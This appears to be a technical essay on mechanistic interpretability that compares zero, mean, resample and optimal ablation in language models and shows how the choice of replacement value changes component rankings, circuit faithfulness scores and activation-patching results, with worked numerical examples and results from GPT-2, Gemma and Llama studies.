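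The second model outputs $(h(x) - 6)^2$. Since 5 and 7 are both one away from 6, the full model outputs 1 on every input. With zero ablation it outputs 36, which is off by 35, for a loss of 1,225. With mean ablation it outputs 0, for a loss of 1. Resample ablation substitutes 5 or 7, both of which give the correct output, so either value can be the constant used in optimal ablation.

| Model's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
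|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h(x)$ | 37 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $(h(x) - 6)^2$ | 1,225 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second model's output doesn't depend on whether the component outputs 5 or 7, so a measure of how much the model uses that information should be zero. Mean ablation gives 1 because it sets the component to 6, a value it never takes. Li and Janson show that this can't happen under squared loss if the model's output is linear in the activation and the slope doesn't vary with the activation, because the mean is then the best constant. The first model meets both conditions. Large networks mostly don't, although the mean may still be a fair approximation where the later computation is close to linear.

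Real networks also contain components for which the mean is a poor choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in convolutional networks trained to classify small images, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found that most individual activations inside attention heads were centred on zero, but a minority were not. One in the language model RoBERTa had a distribution with two peaks, neither at zero. They proposed peak ablation, which replaces each activation with its most common value.

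Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen activations and measured how well each model still worked. With half of them ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with peak ablation, 49.7 with mean ablation, 48.0 with zero ablation and, at best, 27.0 with resampling. No method was best in every test. In RoBERTa with 90 per cent ablated, zero ablation did better than mean or peak ablation. The poor result for resampling is also specific to the set-up, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text rather than from the test text.

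### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model's performance. In deletion, later layers lose the information the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement supplies wrong information. It may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the activations of other components, producing a combination that never arose in training.

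They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. The full model assigns probability 1 to the correct class. A model that had lost only the component's information should assign 0.5 to each class. The KL divergence between these two predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong class, and the KL divergence is infinite.

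Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried about the input. Li and Janson call such methods total ablations, meaning that the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Adding noise to the activation, or replacing it with the activation from a paired prompt that shares most of its words with the original, is only a partial ablation because some information survives. Since all total ablations delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any difference in loss gap to spoofing and prefer the total ablation with the smallest gap.

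### Why optimal ablation has the smallest gap

The proof is short. For a fixed replacement $a$, let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,L\big(f(X, a), f(X)\big)$$

be the average loss. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that makes $g$ as small as possible, so its gap is $g(a^*)$. Now take any other total ablation and call its replacement $A$, which may be a constant or a random draw. Because $A$ is independent of the input, the cases in which $A$ happens to equal $a$ contain the same mix of inputs as $D$ does, and their average loss is $g(a)$. The overall gap is the average of these losses over the possible values of $A$:

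$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\geq\; g(a^*).$$

An average of $g$ cannot be lower than its minimum. In the first 5-or-7 model, for example, $g(5)$ and $g(7)$ are both 2, so resample ablation has a gap of 2, but $g(6)$ is 1.

The argument fails if the replacement depends on the input. A replacement that copied the real activation would have a gap of zero, and one that depended only partly on the input could also have a gap below $g(a^*)$.

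The result also holds only for one loss and one reference distribution at a time. Li and Janson measure the distance from the full model's own predictions, while *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits its constants to minimise prediction error on the task data. The best constant can differ between the two. Suppose the correct answer in the first 5-or-7 model is always 8. The full model's average squared error is then $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$. A constant of 8 reduces this to zero, so by this measure ablating the component improves the model. A constant of 6 still best matches the full model's own predictions.

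No formula gives the best constant, $a^*$, for a neural network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. This search may not reach $a^*$, and the measured gap is then larger than the true minimum.

### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object identification task and measured the loss gap in KL divergence. They also patched in activations from prompts with other, randomly chosen names, and compared how the methods ranked the components.

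| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with patching from other names | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

For the median component, choosing a better constant removes two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap. The differences are larger when the gaps are averaged across components, with the optimal-ablation gap at 6 per cent of the zero-ablation gap and 9 per cent of the mean-ablation gap. This suggests that the excess is concentrated in the components that seem most important under the older methods, and these are the components researchers tend to write about.

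The last row shows that the choice of method changes the order of the components as well as the scale, most of all for zero ablation, so a researcher can't assume that the order from one method would hold under another. Li and Janson take the high correlation for optimal ablation as evidence in its favour because they consider patching from well-matched prompts the best of the earlier measures, but this will persuade only readers who share their view of those prompts.

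A label such as "mean ablation" leaves some choices to the implementation. Li and Janson calculate a separate mean for each position in the prompt, but they pool the later positions because prompts vary in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. In zero and optimal ablation, they also do not ablate the first position. It holds a padding token that is identical in every prompt, and heads often read from it when nothing else in the text is relevant.

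A programming mistake can matter more than the choice of replacement value. The outputs of the heads in a layer sit side by side in one vector until an output matrix mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice after the mixing, instead of before, removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. A paper would describe both versions as "zero ablation". *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared them on a copying task. The measured effects of individual heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (0.057), and the lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

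### Cases where the methods agree

Zero and mean ablation often lead to the same conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance by 40.6 per cent and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3 per cent, a difference well within the variation between samples of problems. Zeroing five random heads lowered performance by about 6 per cent.

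*Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small mattered most for recalling facts under both methods, although the effect sizes differed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads returned the models to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the activation from a matching prompt with ordinary sums. The agreement among the three replacements at 100 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because any ablation strong enough to break the behaviour would reach the same ceiling.

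These effects are all large, and the claims are coarse, such as that a group of heads matters or that a particular layer comes first. Such claims seem to survive a change of replacement better than effect sizes or full rankings do. Three examples aren't enough to establish a rule, and researchers have more reason to report a robustness check that succeeded than one that failed.

### Is optimal ablation the canonical choice?

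Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense". They argue that measuring a component's importance means asking how well the model could have done without it. If two ablations both remove all of the component's information but one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information. The argument works if importance is defined this way, and the proof shows that the answer is unique. Optimal ablation is the best available measure of how much a model needs a component's information about the input.

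The optimal constant is the replacement that most helps the remaining parts perform the task, so they may produce the answer differently from how the model normally does. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not use for the task before. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many such mechanisms idle would waste capacity. But Pochinkov and colleagues describe redundancy as common in the circuits researchers have studied, even when training did not encourage it. The method's results on whole circuits are also mixed. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), it helped some circuits reproduce the full model's errors but left large discrepancies in others.

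Other questions call for other replacements. An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computing time needs to know what happens when its output is set to zero, unless she is willing to store a constant in its place. The 36 points of loss from the missing average, which count as a distortion under the definition of spoofing, are most of the effect she needs to measure. Resample ablation suits someone who wants to know how far the output typically moves when a component responds as if to a different prompt. In the first 5-or-7 model that figure is 2, and the optimal gap of 1 would understate it.

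Park and colleagues chose zero for a reason like the engineer's. They wanted to know what happens when a group of attention heads is switched off completely, and they studied heads that become active when a language model is trained to reason at length. They had first tried mean ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Ablating five of the new "reasoning heads" cut its score on a set of competition maths problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five heads that the model had used before the training. Because the two drops were similar, they describe mean ablation as weakly discriminative. They add that maths prompts vary too much in length and content to give a good reference distribution.

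The second reason is better than the first. If two groups of heads are equally important, a good ablation should lower the score by about the same amount for each. Zero ablation did show a difference on the same problems, but in the direction less favourable to the paper's thesis. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the older ones. Removing a third group, which the researchers had identified using trivia questions, reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. The model may have needed those heads to reason, or it may have stopped producing usable text. Park and colleagues rightly treat a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

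Zero would be a neutral value for a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson point out that this does little to help study an existing model, because retraining it produces a different model. Dropout also trains a network to spread the same work over many components, which makes their individual roles harder to identify.

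In an appendix, Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any measure of importance is the correct one. That seems right, and it fits their results better than the word "canonical" does, because optimal ablation is canonical only for the question they start from.

### Directions and learned features

Researchers often ablate a single direction in the residual stream, such as one associated with refusing a request. Let $v$ be a vector of length one in that direction. The activation's reading along it is $h \cdot v$, and there are again several values to which a researcher can set the reading:

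$$\text{to zero:}\quad h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{to the mean:}\quad h - (h \cdot v)\,v + (\mu \cdot v)\,v$$

Projecting an activation's component along $v$ to zero and projecting it to the mean give results that differ by the fixed vector $(\mu \cdot v)\,v$, so the methods agree only if the mean component along $v$ is zero. If that component is 5 on half of the prompts and 7 on the rest, projecting to the mean moves each activation by 1, while projecting to zero moves it by 5 or 7. An optimal version would fit the constant along $v$ instead of fixing it in advance.

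Current work still ablates a direction by setting the activation's component along it to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a language model, using a direction fitted to responses that derail, and most of the derailing stopped. Removing a random direction as a control changed the wording of more than 40 out of 50 responses but preserved the behaviour. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the fitted direction, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on how the component varies or on its mean. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the mean activation, so zeroing the component along it shifts the mean very little. Setting the component along the fitted direction to its mean instead of zero would have tested this.

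Li and Janson also extend optimal ablation from one constant to several, choosing the best one for each input. This tests whether a component only sorts inputs into a few classes. In the first 5-or-7 model, allowing two constants reduces the loss from 1 to 0, which correctly identifies the component as a two-way switch. Because the choice of constant depends on the input, this is no longer a total ablation.

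Learned features need separate treatment because they are usually off. Researchers commonly obtain them from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a constant. For any one feature, the strength is zero on most inputs. Zero is therefore a value the rest of the model meets all the time, unlike a head whose entire output is zero.

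Mean ablation of a feature depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one token in a hundred and is otherwise off. Over ordinary text its mean is 0.1, so mean and zero ablation are nearly the same. But over prompts that a researcher picked because they activate the feature, the mean could be close to 10. Mean ablation on those prompts would then change almost nothing, however much the model relied on the feature.

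### One feature, two answers

An independent researcher ran into a similar problem while trying to find the head that drives a feature. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a recently seen word, and the researcher measured it on 2,000 artificial sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again, so that the model should predict B. The next step was to ablate the heads of layer 12 one at a time and record how the feature's strength changed. The changes for four of the heads were:

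| Head ablated | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 clearly appears to drive the feature. With mean ablation, the feature gets slightly stronger when head 3 is ablated, and ablating any one head changes it by no more than about 14 per cent. The researcher concluded that the apparent circuit was an artifact of zero ablation forcing the head into a state that it never reaches in training.

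That explanation is plausible, but the mean-ablation result doesn't rule out head 3. The researcher averaged each head's output over the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals the repetition in all of them, the average includes part of that signal, so mean ablation preserves that part. In terms of $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, the table shows that the feature depends on the head's average output and not on how the output varies between these sequences. Averaging over text without repetitions would help show whether the important part of $\mu$ signals repetition or is a constant present everywhere.

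The two methods agreed on another case in the same experiment, where ablating head 6 lowered a different feature, one that responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30 per cent with either replacement. Their disagreement involves only one head and one feature, in one layer of one model, so it does not show how often they diverge this much. The researcher did not try resample ablation, and reports that the qualitative finding held across three training runs of the autoencoder but warns that the effect sizes come from a single run.

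## How the ablation value decides what counts as the circuit

Ablating a single component shows how much the model loses without it. Calling a small set of components a circuit is a stronger claim, because it means the set can carry out a task largely on its own. To test this, researchers ablate everything else, so they supply most of the activations in the test. The score then depends on those values as well as on the circuit.

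### How to test a circuit

The usual test runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run leaves the model intact and gives a logit difference $d_M(x)$. The second replaces every activation outside the circuit $C$ with a baseline value and gives $d_C(x)$. The score is the logit difference recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)} \times 100.$$

If the full model scores "Mary" higher than "John" by 4 and the circuit scores it higher by 3.5, the circuit recovers 87.5 per cent of that difference. A result near 100 per cent counts as high faithfulness.

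The score can go above 100 per cent or below 0. If the components outside the circuit lower the difference by 1 on balance, ablating them raises it from 4 to 5, a recovery of 125 per cent. A negative score means the ablated model ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

A circuit can also specify edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output. Because each component reads a sum, a researcher can replace one term for one reader and leave it unchanged for all the others. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, writes the input to a reader $r$ as

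$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[z_{wr}\,a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\,\tilde a_w\right],$$

where $w$ runs over the earlier components, $a_w$ is the actual output of $w$, and $\tilde a_w$ is its baseline value. The switch $z_{wr}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Ablating a whole component, or node, closes all its outgoing edges at once.

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such test:

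- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a run on the prompt under study or repair a run on an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

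### Information that every prompt shares

The replacement value matters because an activation can carry both information that varies between task prompts, such as which name occurs twice, and information that is the same on all of them, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Mean and resample ablation usually draw on prompts built from the same templates, so the replacement activations still carry the constant information, whereas zero ablation removes both kinds.

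Suppose head A adds 4 to the logits of both names on every prompt. Head B adds 3 to the right name and subtracts 3 from the other, and the word "the" always has a logit of 5. If the proposed circuit contains only head B, the test has to ablate head A:

| Treatment of head A | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Prediction | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 7 | 1 | 5 | "Mary" | 6 |
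| Mean or resample ablation | 7 | 1 | 5 | "Mary" | 6 |
| Zero ablation | 3 | −3 | 5 | "the" | 6 |

Head B alone is enough to predict "Mary" under mean or resample ablation, while under zero ablation the circuit also needs head A. Both results are correct, but they concern different tasks. Under mean ablation the circuit only has to select between two names, whereas under zero ablation it also has to predict that a name comes next.

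The last column shows that the output measure also matters. The logit difference is 6 in every row because head A raises both names equally, so a researcher who scored circuits by logit difference would not notice that zero ablation had broken the prediction. In a real network, head A would also feed later components, so zeroing it could change the difference indirectly. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the choice of a name over other words should use both zero ablation and a measure that compares names with other words.

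### The 87 per cent circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their means over ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names. They calculated a separate mean for each token position, from about seven prompts per template. The circuit includes each head only at specific positions, so they also ablated those heads at all other positions. They did not treat MLP layers as nodes, so they did not ablate them.

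Miller and colleagues changed one detail at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of using their mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more ABC prompts to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Test only prompts that begin with the repeated name in second place, or only those with it in first place | Higher for one order of names than for the other |
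| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100 per cent and others below 0. The drop from mean to resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.

The most troubling change is from ablating nodes to ablating edges. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads open, including those they had excluded. Ablating edges at the specified positions matches their hypothesis most closely, and it gave a median score well above 100 per cent. The excluded connections therefore seem, on balance, to have worked against the right answer. From that score alone, a researcher would have known that the circuit was missing something the model does, whereas 87 per cent makes the circuit look nearly complete.

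The order of averaging matters because some prompts have a very small logit difference in the full model. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives about 98 per cent. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average about 538 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which prevents prompts with very small differences from dominating the result.

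Averaging first also hides how much the prompts differ. If the full model's difference were the same on every prompt, a circuit that recovered none of it on half the prompts and twice as much as the full model on the rest would score 100 per cent. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, since a good description of a mechanism should hold on individual prompts.

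### When the replacement argues for another answer

Two further circuits gave similarly unstable results. One, in a four-layer model without MLP layers, completes a Python function's documentation by copying the next argument's name. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had tested it by resampling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit performed much better with mean activations than with resampled ones. They suggest that Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled edges, and perhaps more if they had replaced edges with means.

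The other circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. The paired prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so a prompt about the American football player Phil Simms might take its replacement activations from one about the baseball player Babe Ruth. The circuit never ranked the right sport first among football, baseball and basketball with resample ablation, but it did far better with mean ablation.

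Suppose, for example, that the circuit adds 3 to the logit of "football" and the rest of the model normally adds 5. Replacing the rest's activations with their mean over athletes from all three sports gives no sport an advantage, so "football" leads by 3. Replacing them with activations from the Babe Ruth prompt adds 5 to "baseball", which then leads by 2. The circuit contributes the same 3 in both tests, but accuracy is 100 per cent in the first and zero in the second.

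The scores with the whole model ablated fit this explanation. When Miller and colleagues replaced all its activations with means, accuracy was about 33 per cent, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resampled activations it was zero, because the model then answers the other prompt. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the circuit can find the answer when the rest of the model is uninformative, while resampling from such pairs tests whether it can outweigh evidence for a wrong answer. The original study by Neel Nanda and colleagues aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found every component it needs, so a score of zero under resampling does not refute it.

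### A model whose program is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so when two tests disagree, it is hard to tell whether one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

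The model has two layers with one attention head each. It doesn't use the first head or the second MLP layer, which leaves the input, the first MLP layer, the second head and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to the second head, which uses only the token positions from that edge. A model without positions could not distinguish earlier characters from later ones. If it averaged over the whole string, for example, it would return 0.4 at every position.

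Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Suppose the replacement comes from the input z, w, w, y, x. The characters are different but their positions are numbered the same way, so the head receives the same position information and the output doesn't change. Resample ablation therefore excludes the edge from the circuit, while zero ablation includes it because setting the edge to zero removes the position information.

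Arthur Conmy and colleagues had used this model in 2023 to evaluate three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and ablates one edge at a time. Subnetwork probing learns which nodes it can switch off without changing the output much, and head importance scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients. All three used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but Conmy and colleagues compared them with a "ground truth" consisting of the edges needed under zero ablation, which no algorithm fully recovered.

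When Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to the edges needed under resample ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses a sequence. They had also rewritten subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to work on edges instead of nodes, which could also explain why those two improved. ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the mismatch between ablations had lowered the scores.

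These models are far simpler than any language model, but they refute the idea that a set of prompts determines one correct circuit. The program, weights and prompts are all fixed and fully known, yet there are two correct circuits. The result also weakens evaluations that check a new algorithm against a published circuit, because a perfect algorithm would score poorly if the researchers who found that circuit used a different ablation.

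### Does a clear question settle the choice?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They recommend zero ablation if the indirect-object circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name, and mean ablation if the circuit should only select which name, given that the model will output one. They also say researchers should test edges with edge ablations and respect any token positions the circuit specifies. For the remaining choices, they think there often isn't a clearly correct method.

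Some readers replied that a sufficiently clear question does have a right ablation. For example, they would use zero ablation to find out what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. This mostly agrees with the two recommendations about names, which also match the ablation to the question. The reply also applies to the sports example, where mean ablation tests the circuit against no answer and resampling tests it against a rival answer.

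A question is incomplete if it specifies only the type of ablation. A mean over ABC prompts preserves the signal that a name comes next, because the next word in every ABC prompt should be a name, whereas a mean over ordinary web text mostly removes that signal, because most words in such text are not names. For this part of the task, the mean over web text is therefore closer to zero ablation than to the mean over ABC prompts, even though researchers might call both "mean ablation".

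In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do a task when everything else was frozen at its mean activation over the pretraining data. The case for this baseline is that the circuit must account for nearly everything specific to the task, while later layers still receive the typical activation levels they were trained on. But the circuit doesn't have to account for what is common to all text, and the ablation can still create combinations of activations that no real text would produce.

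Some of the variation in the indirect-object scores comes only from how many prompts are used to estimate the same baseline. A mean over seven prompts per template is probably still skewed toward the names in those prompts, so a mean over a hundred is a better estimate. Choosing between ABC prompts and web text changes the question, because those two means would still differ with more data.

### Circuits found with one baseline and tested with another

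Two studies from 2026 checked what happens when a researcher keeps the circuit and changes the ablation. Their results seem to conflict.

Senthil Kumar trains a model so that a behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. His method repeatedly closes the edges with the lowest attributions and trains a small set of added weights until the model again matches the original's outputs through the remaining edges. Closed edges carry activations from a paired prompt with a different right answer. He used these instead of zeros so that an edge would not seem important only because removing it produced unfamiliar activations. On 30 of 32 task and model combinations, the circuits had fewer edges than those from the strongest existing method he tested, by a factor of about eight on average.

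Some of these circuits depend completely on that baseline. On the Python documentation task, he retested three with mean ablation:

| Model | Edges kept | Edges in the full model | Share of edges closed | Accuracy with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 3,537 | 98.2% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 20,329 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 8,993 | 94.3% | 0.92 |

With paired prompts, the final circuits for these three models had between 3 and 697 edges and accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00. Guessing among the four argument names would give 0.25, so a score of 0.00 means the ablated models consistently chose a wrong name. The right answer is always the third argument, so a model whose ablated parts always biased it toward another position would score 0.00.

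Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from models he had not trained, as long as they closed a comparable share of edges. This counts against the explanation that training had adapted the models to the paired activations. The circuits that survived other ablations generally kept most of the model, and he suggests that sensitivity increases with the number of ablated edges. The three circuits in the table fit that pattern, since the one that survived had the smallest share of edges closed, but three cases on one task are weak support. He cautions that the edge counts don't imply that a circuit works when everything else is set to zero.

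Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less sensitivity to the ablation value. They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attributions, and they kept those selected for at least half of the prompts as the circuit. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on 200 new prompts. In an appendix, they repeated the experiments, replacing each activation with its mean over the task's altered prompts instead of zero.

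Accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one attribution method and 0.80 with another. The main findings held under both ablations. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers did little more damage to that task than ablating another task's circuit. With the first attribution method, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 36.1 points.

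The two studies are compatible because they ablate opposite parts of the model. Li and Subramani ablate the circuit to test whether the model needs it, while Senthil Kumar ablates everything else to test whether the circuit is enough. The ablation values can affect the result much more in Senthil Kumar's test, because the researcher chooses the values on more than nine tenths of the edges. In Li and Subramani's test, most of the model still computes its own activations.

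Zero and mean ablation may also agree partly because the test removes so much of the model. With the first attribution method, the selected tenth of Gemma-2-2B's components contained between 20 and 24 of its 26 MLP layers on average, depending on the task. Replacing the outputs of nearly all the MLP layers would probably ruin most tasks, whatever the replacement values. Li and Subramani also kept the same circuits in both experiments, so the correlation doesn't show that searching with zero ablation would select the same components as searching with mean ablation. The result supports their claims about necessity and specificity, but not a general claim that the choice between zero and mean ablation is unimportant.

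One of their findings shows how easy it is to confuse information that prompts share with information that varies between them. In Gemma-2-2B, they zeroed 256 learned features that had high attributions on at least half of the indirect-object prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. But zeroing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the altered prompts kept the template and swapped the names. Only features whose activation differed between the two versions could get a score, so a feature that encoded only the template would have scored zero.

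### What a standard baseline leaves out

The MIB benchmark fixes the baseline, which removes one source of disagreement between studies that use it to compare search algorithms. It provides a counterfactual prompt for each task prompt, and the parts of the model outside a circuit take their activations from the run on that counterfactual.

The choice of baseline also determines which information counts as constant. Li and Subramani took several of their tasks from MIB. For indirect object identification, the counterfactual swaps the two names, so the correct answer changes but the template does not. For multiple-choice science questions, the counterfactual reorders the answers, so the correct letter changes.

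Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so if the options follow the question in the science example, the model's activations on the question are identical in both runs, and replacing one set with the other changes nothing. A circuit can therefore get a perfect score without the components that retrieve scientific knowledge while the model processes the question. It only needs the components that match that knowledge to the options and find the right letter. That process is reasonable to study, but calling the result "the circuit for answering science questions" would claim more than the test can support.

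Swapping the names also affects how to read a score, because the fully ablated model now prefers the wrong answer instead of having no preference. Evaluations with paired prompts therefore often measure recovery from the fully ablated model upwards. Senthil Kumar uses

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{ablated})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for tasks with two candidate answers. Suppose it is 4 in the full model, −4 in the fully ablated one and 0 with the circuit in place. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0 per cent, while this one gives 50. The circuit has moved the model halfway from the wrong answer to the right one, although it has not yet produced a preference for the right one. Scores from the two formulas are comparable only if the fully ablated model has a logit difference of about zero.

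### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests intervenes on the circuit's own activations, so they can show that a set of components is enough for a task, but not that each component does what the researcher thinks. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both claims. Miller and colleagues describe it as resampling activations inside the circuit as well as outside it.

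The researcher first states what each component computes, and this hypothesis determines which activations should be interchangeable. If a component only detects whether a number is even, its activations on 8 and 14 should be interchangeable. If a head only signals whether the first or second name is repeated, its activation on a prompt about John and Mary should be interchangeable with its activation on one about Gary and Nora, as long as the name in the same position is repeated. The researcher makes all these replacements together and checks whether the output is preserved. The researcher assumes that components outside the circuit contribute nothing relevant, so their activations can come from any prompt in the reference distribution.

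This is a stricter test because a component can belong in the circuit and still have the wrong description. Suppose the head in the example also passes on the name itself, and later components use it. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss the mistake because the head keeps its real activation. Causal scrubbing would replace the head's signal about John with one about Gary, and performance would fall.

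The method also treats each path from input to output separately, because one component may feed several others for different reasons. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 possibilities per layer and about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths over 12 layers, not counting token positions. Miller and colleagues say the method is often intractable in practice, and they left it out of their experiments. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) later simplified it by dropping the requirement to explain every component, and went back to testing which paths matter.

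A hypothesis can pass the test without being informative. The claim that every component depends on every detail of its input would pass automatically, because no other prompt would qualify as a source of replacements. Causal scrubbing still needs a reference distribution. If every available prompt comes from the indirect-object templates, each replacement activation carries the signal that a name comes next, and a hypothesis that omits this signal can pass. To test whether the hypothesis explains why the model chooses a name over other words, the researcher would have to include prompts where the next word isn't a name.

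## Corrupted prompts in activation patching

Some of the circuit tests above take their replacement activations from a paired prompt. Researchers also use such pairs to find the important components, by patching one component at a time and recording how the output changes. The baseline is the corrupted prompt, which is either a second sentence or the original sentence with added noise.

### Three runs

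Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

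She repeats the third run for every component of interest. If patching a component makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

To compare components, researchers usually normalise the effect, much as Senthil Kumar does for whole circuits. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

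An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Suppose LD is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises LD from −6 to 3 has an effect of 9/12, or 0.75.

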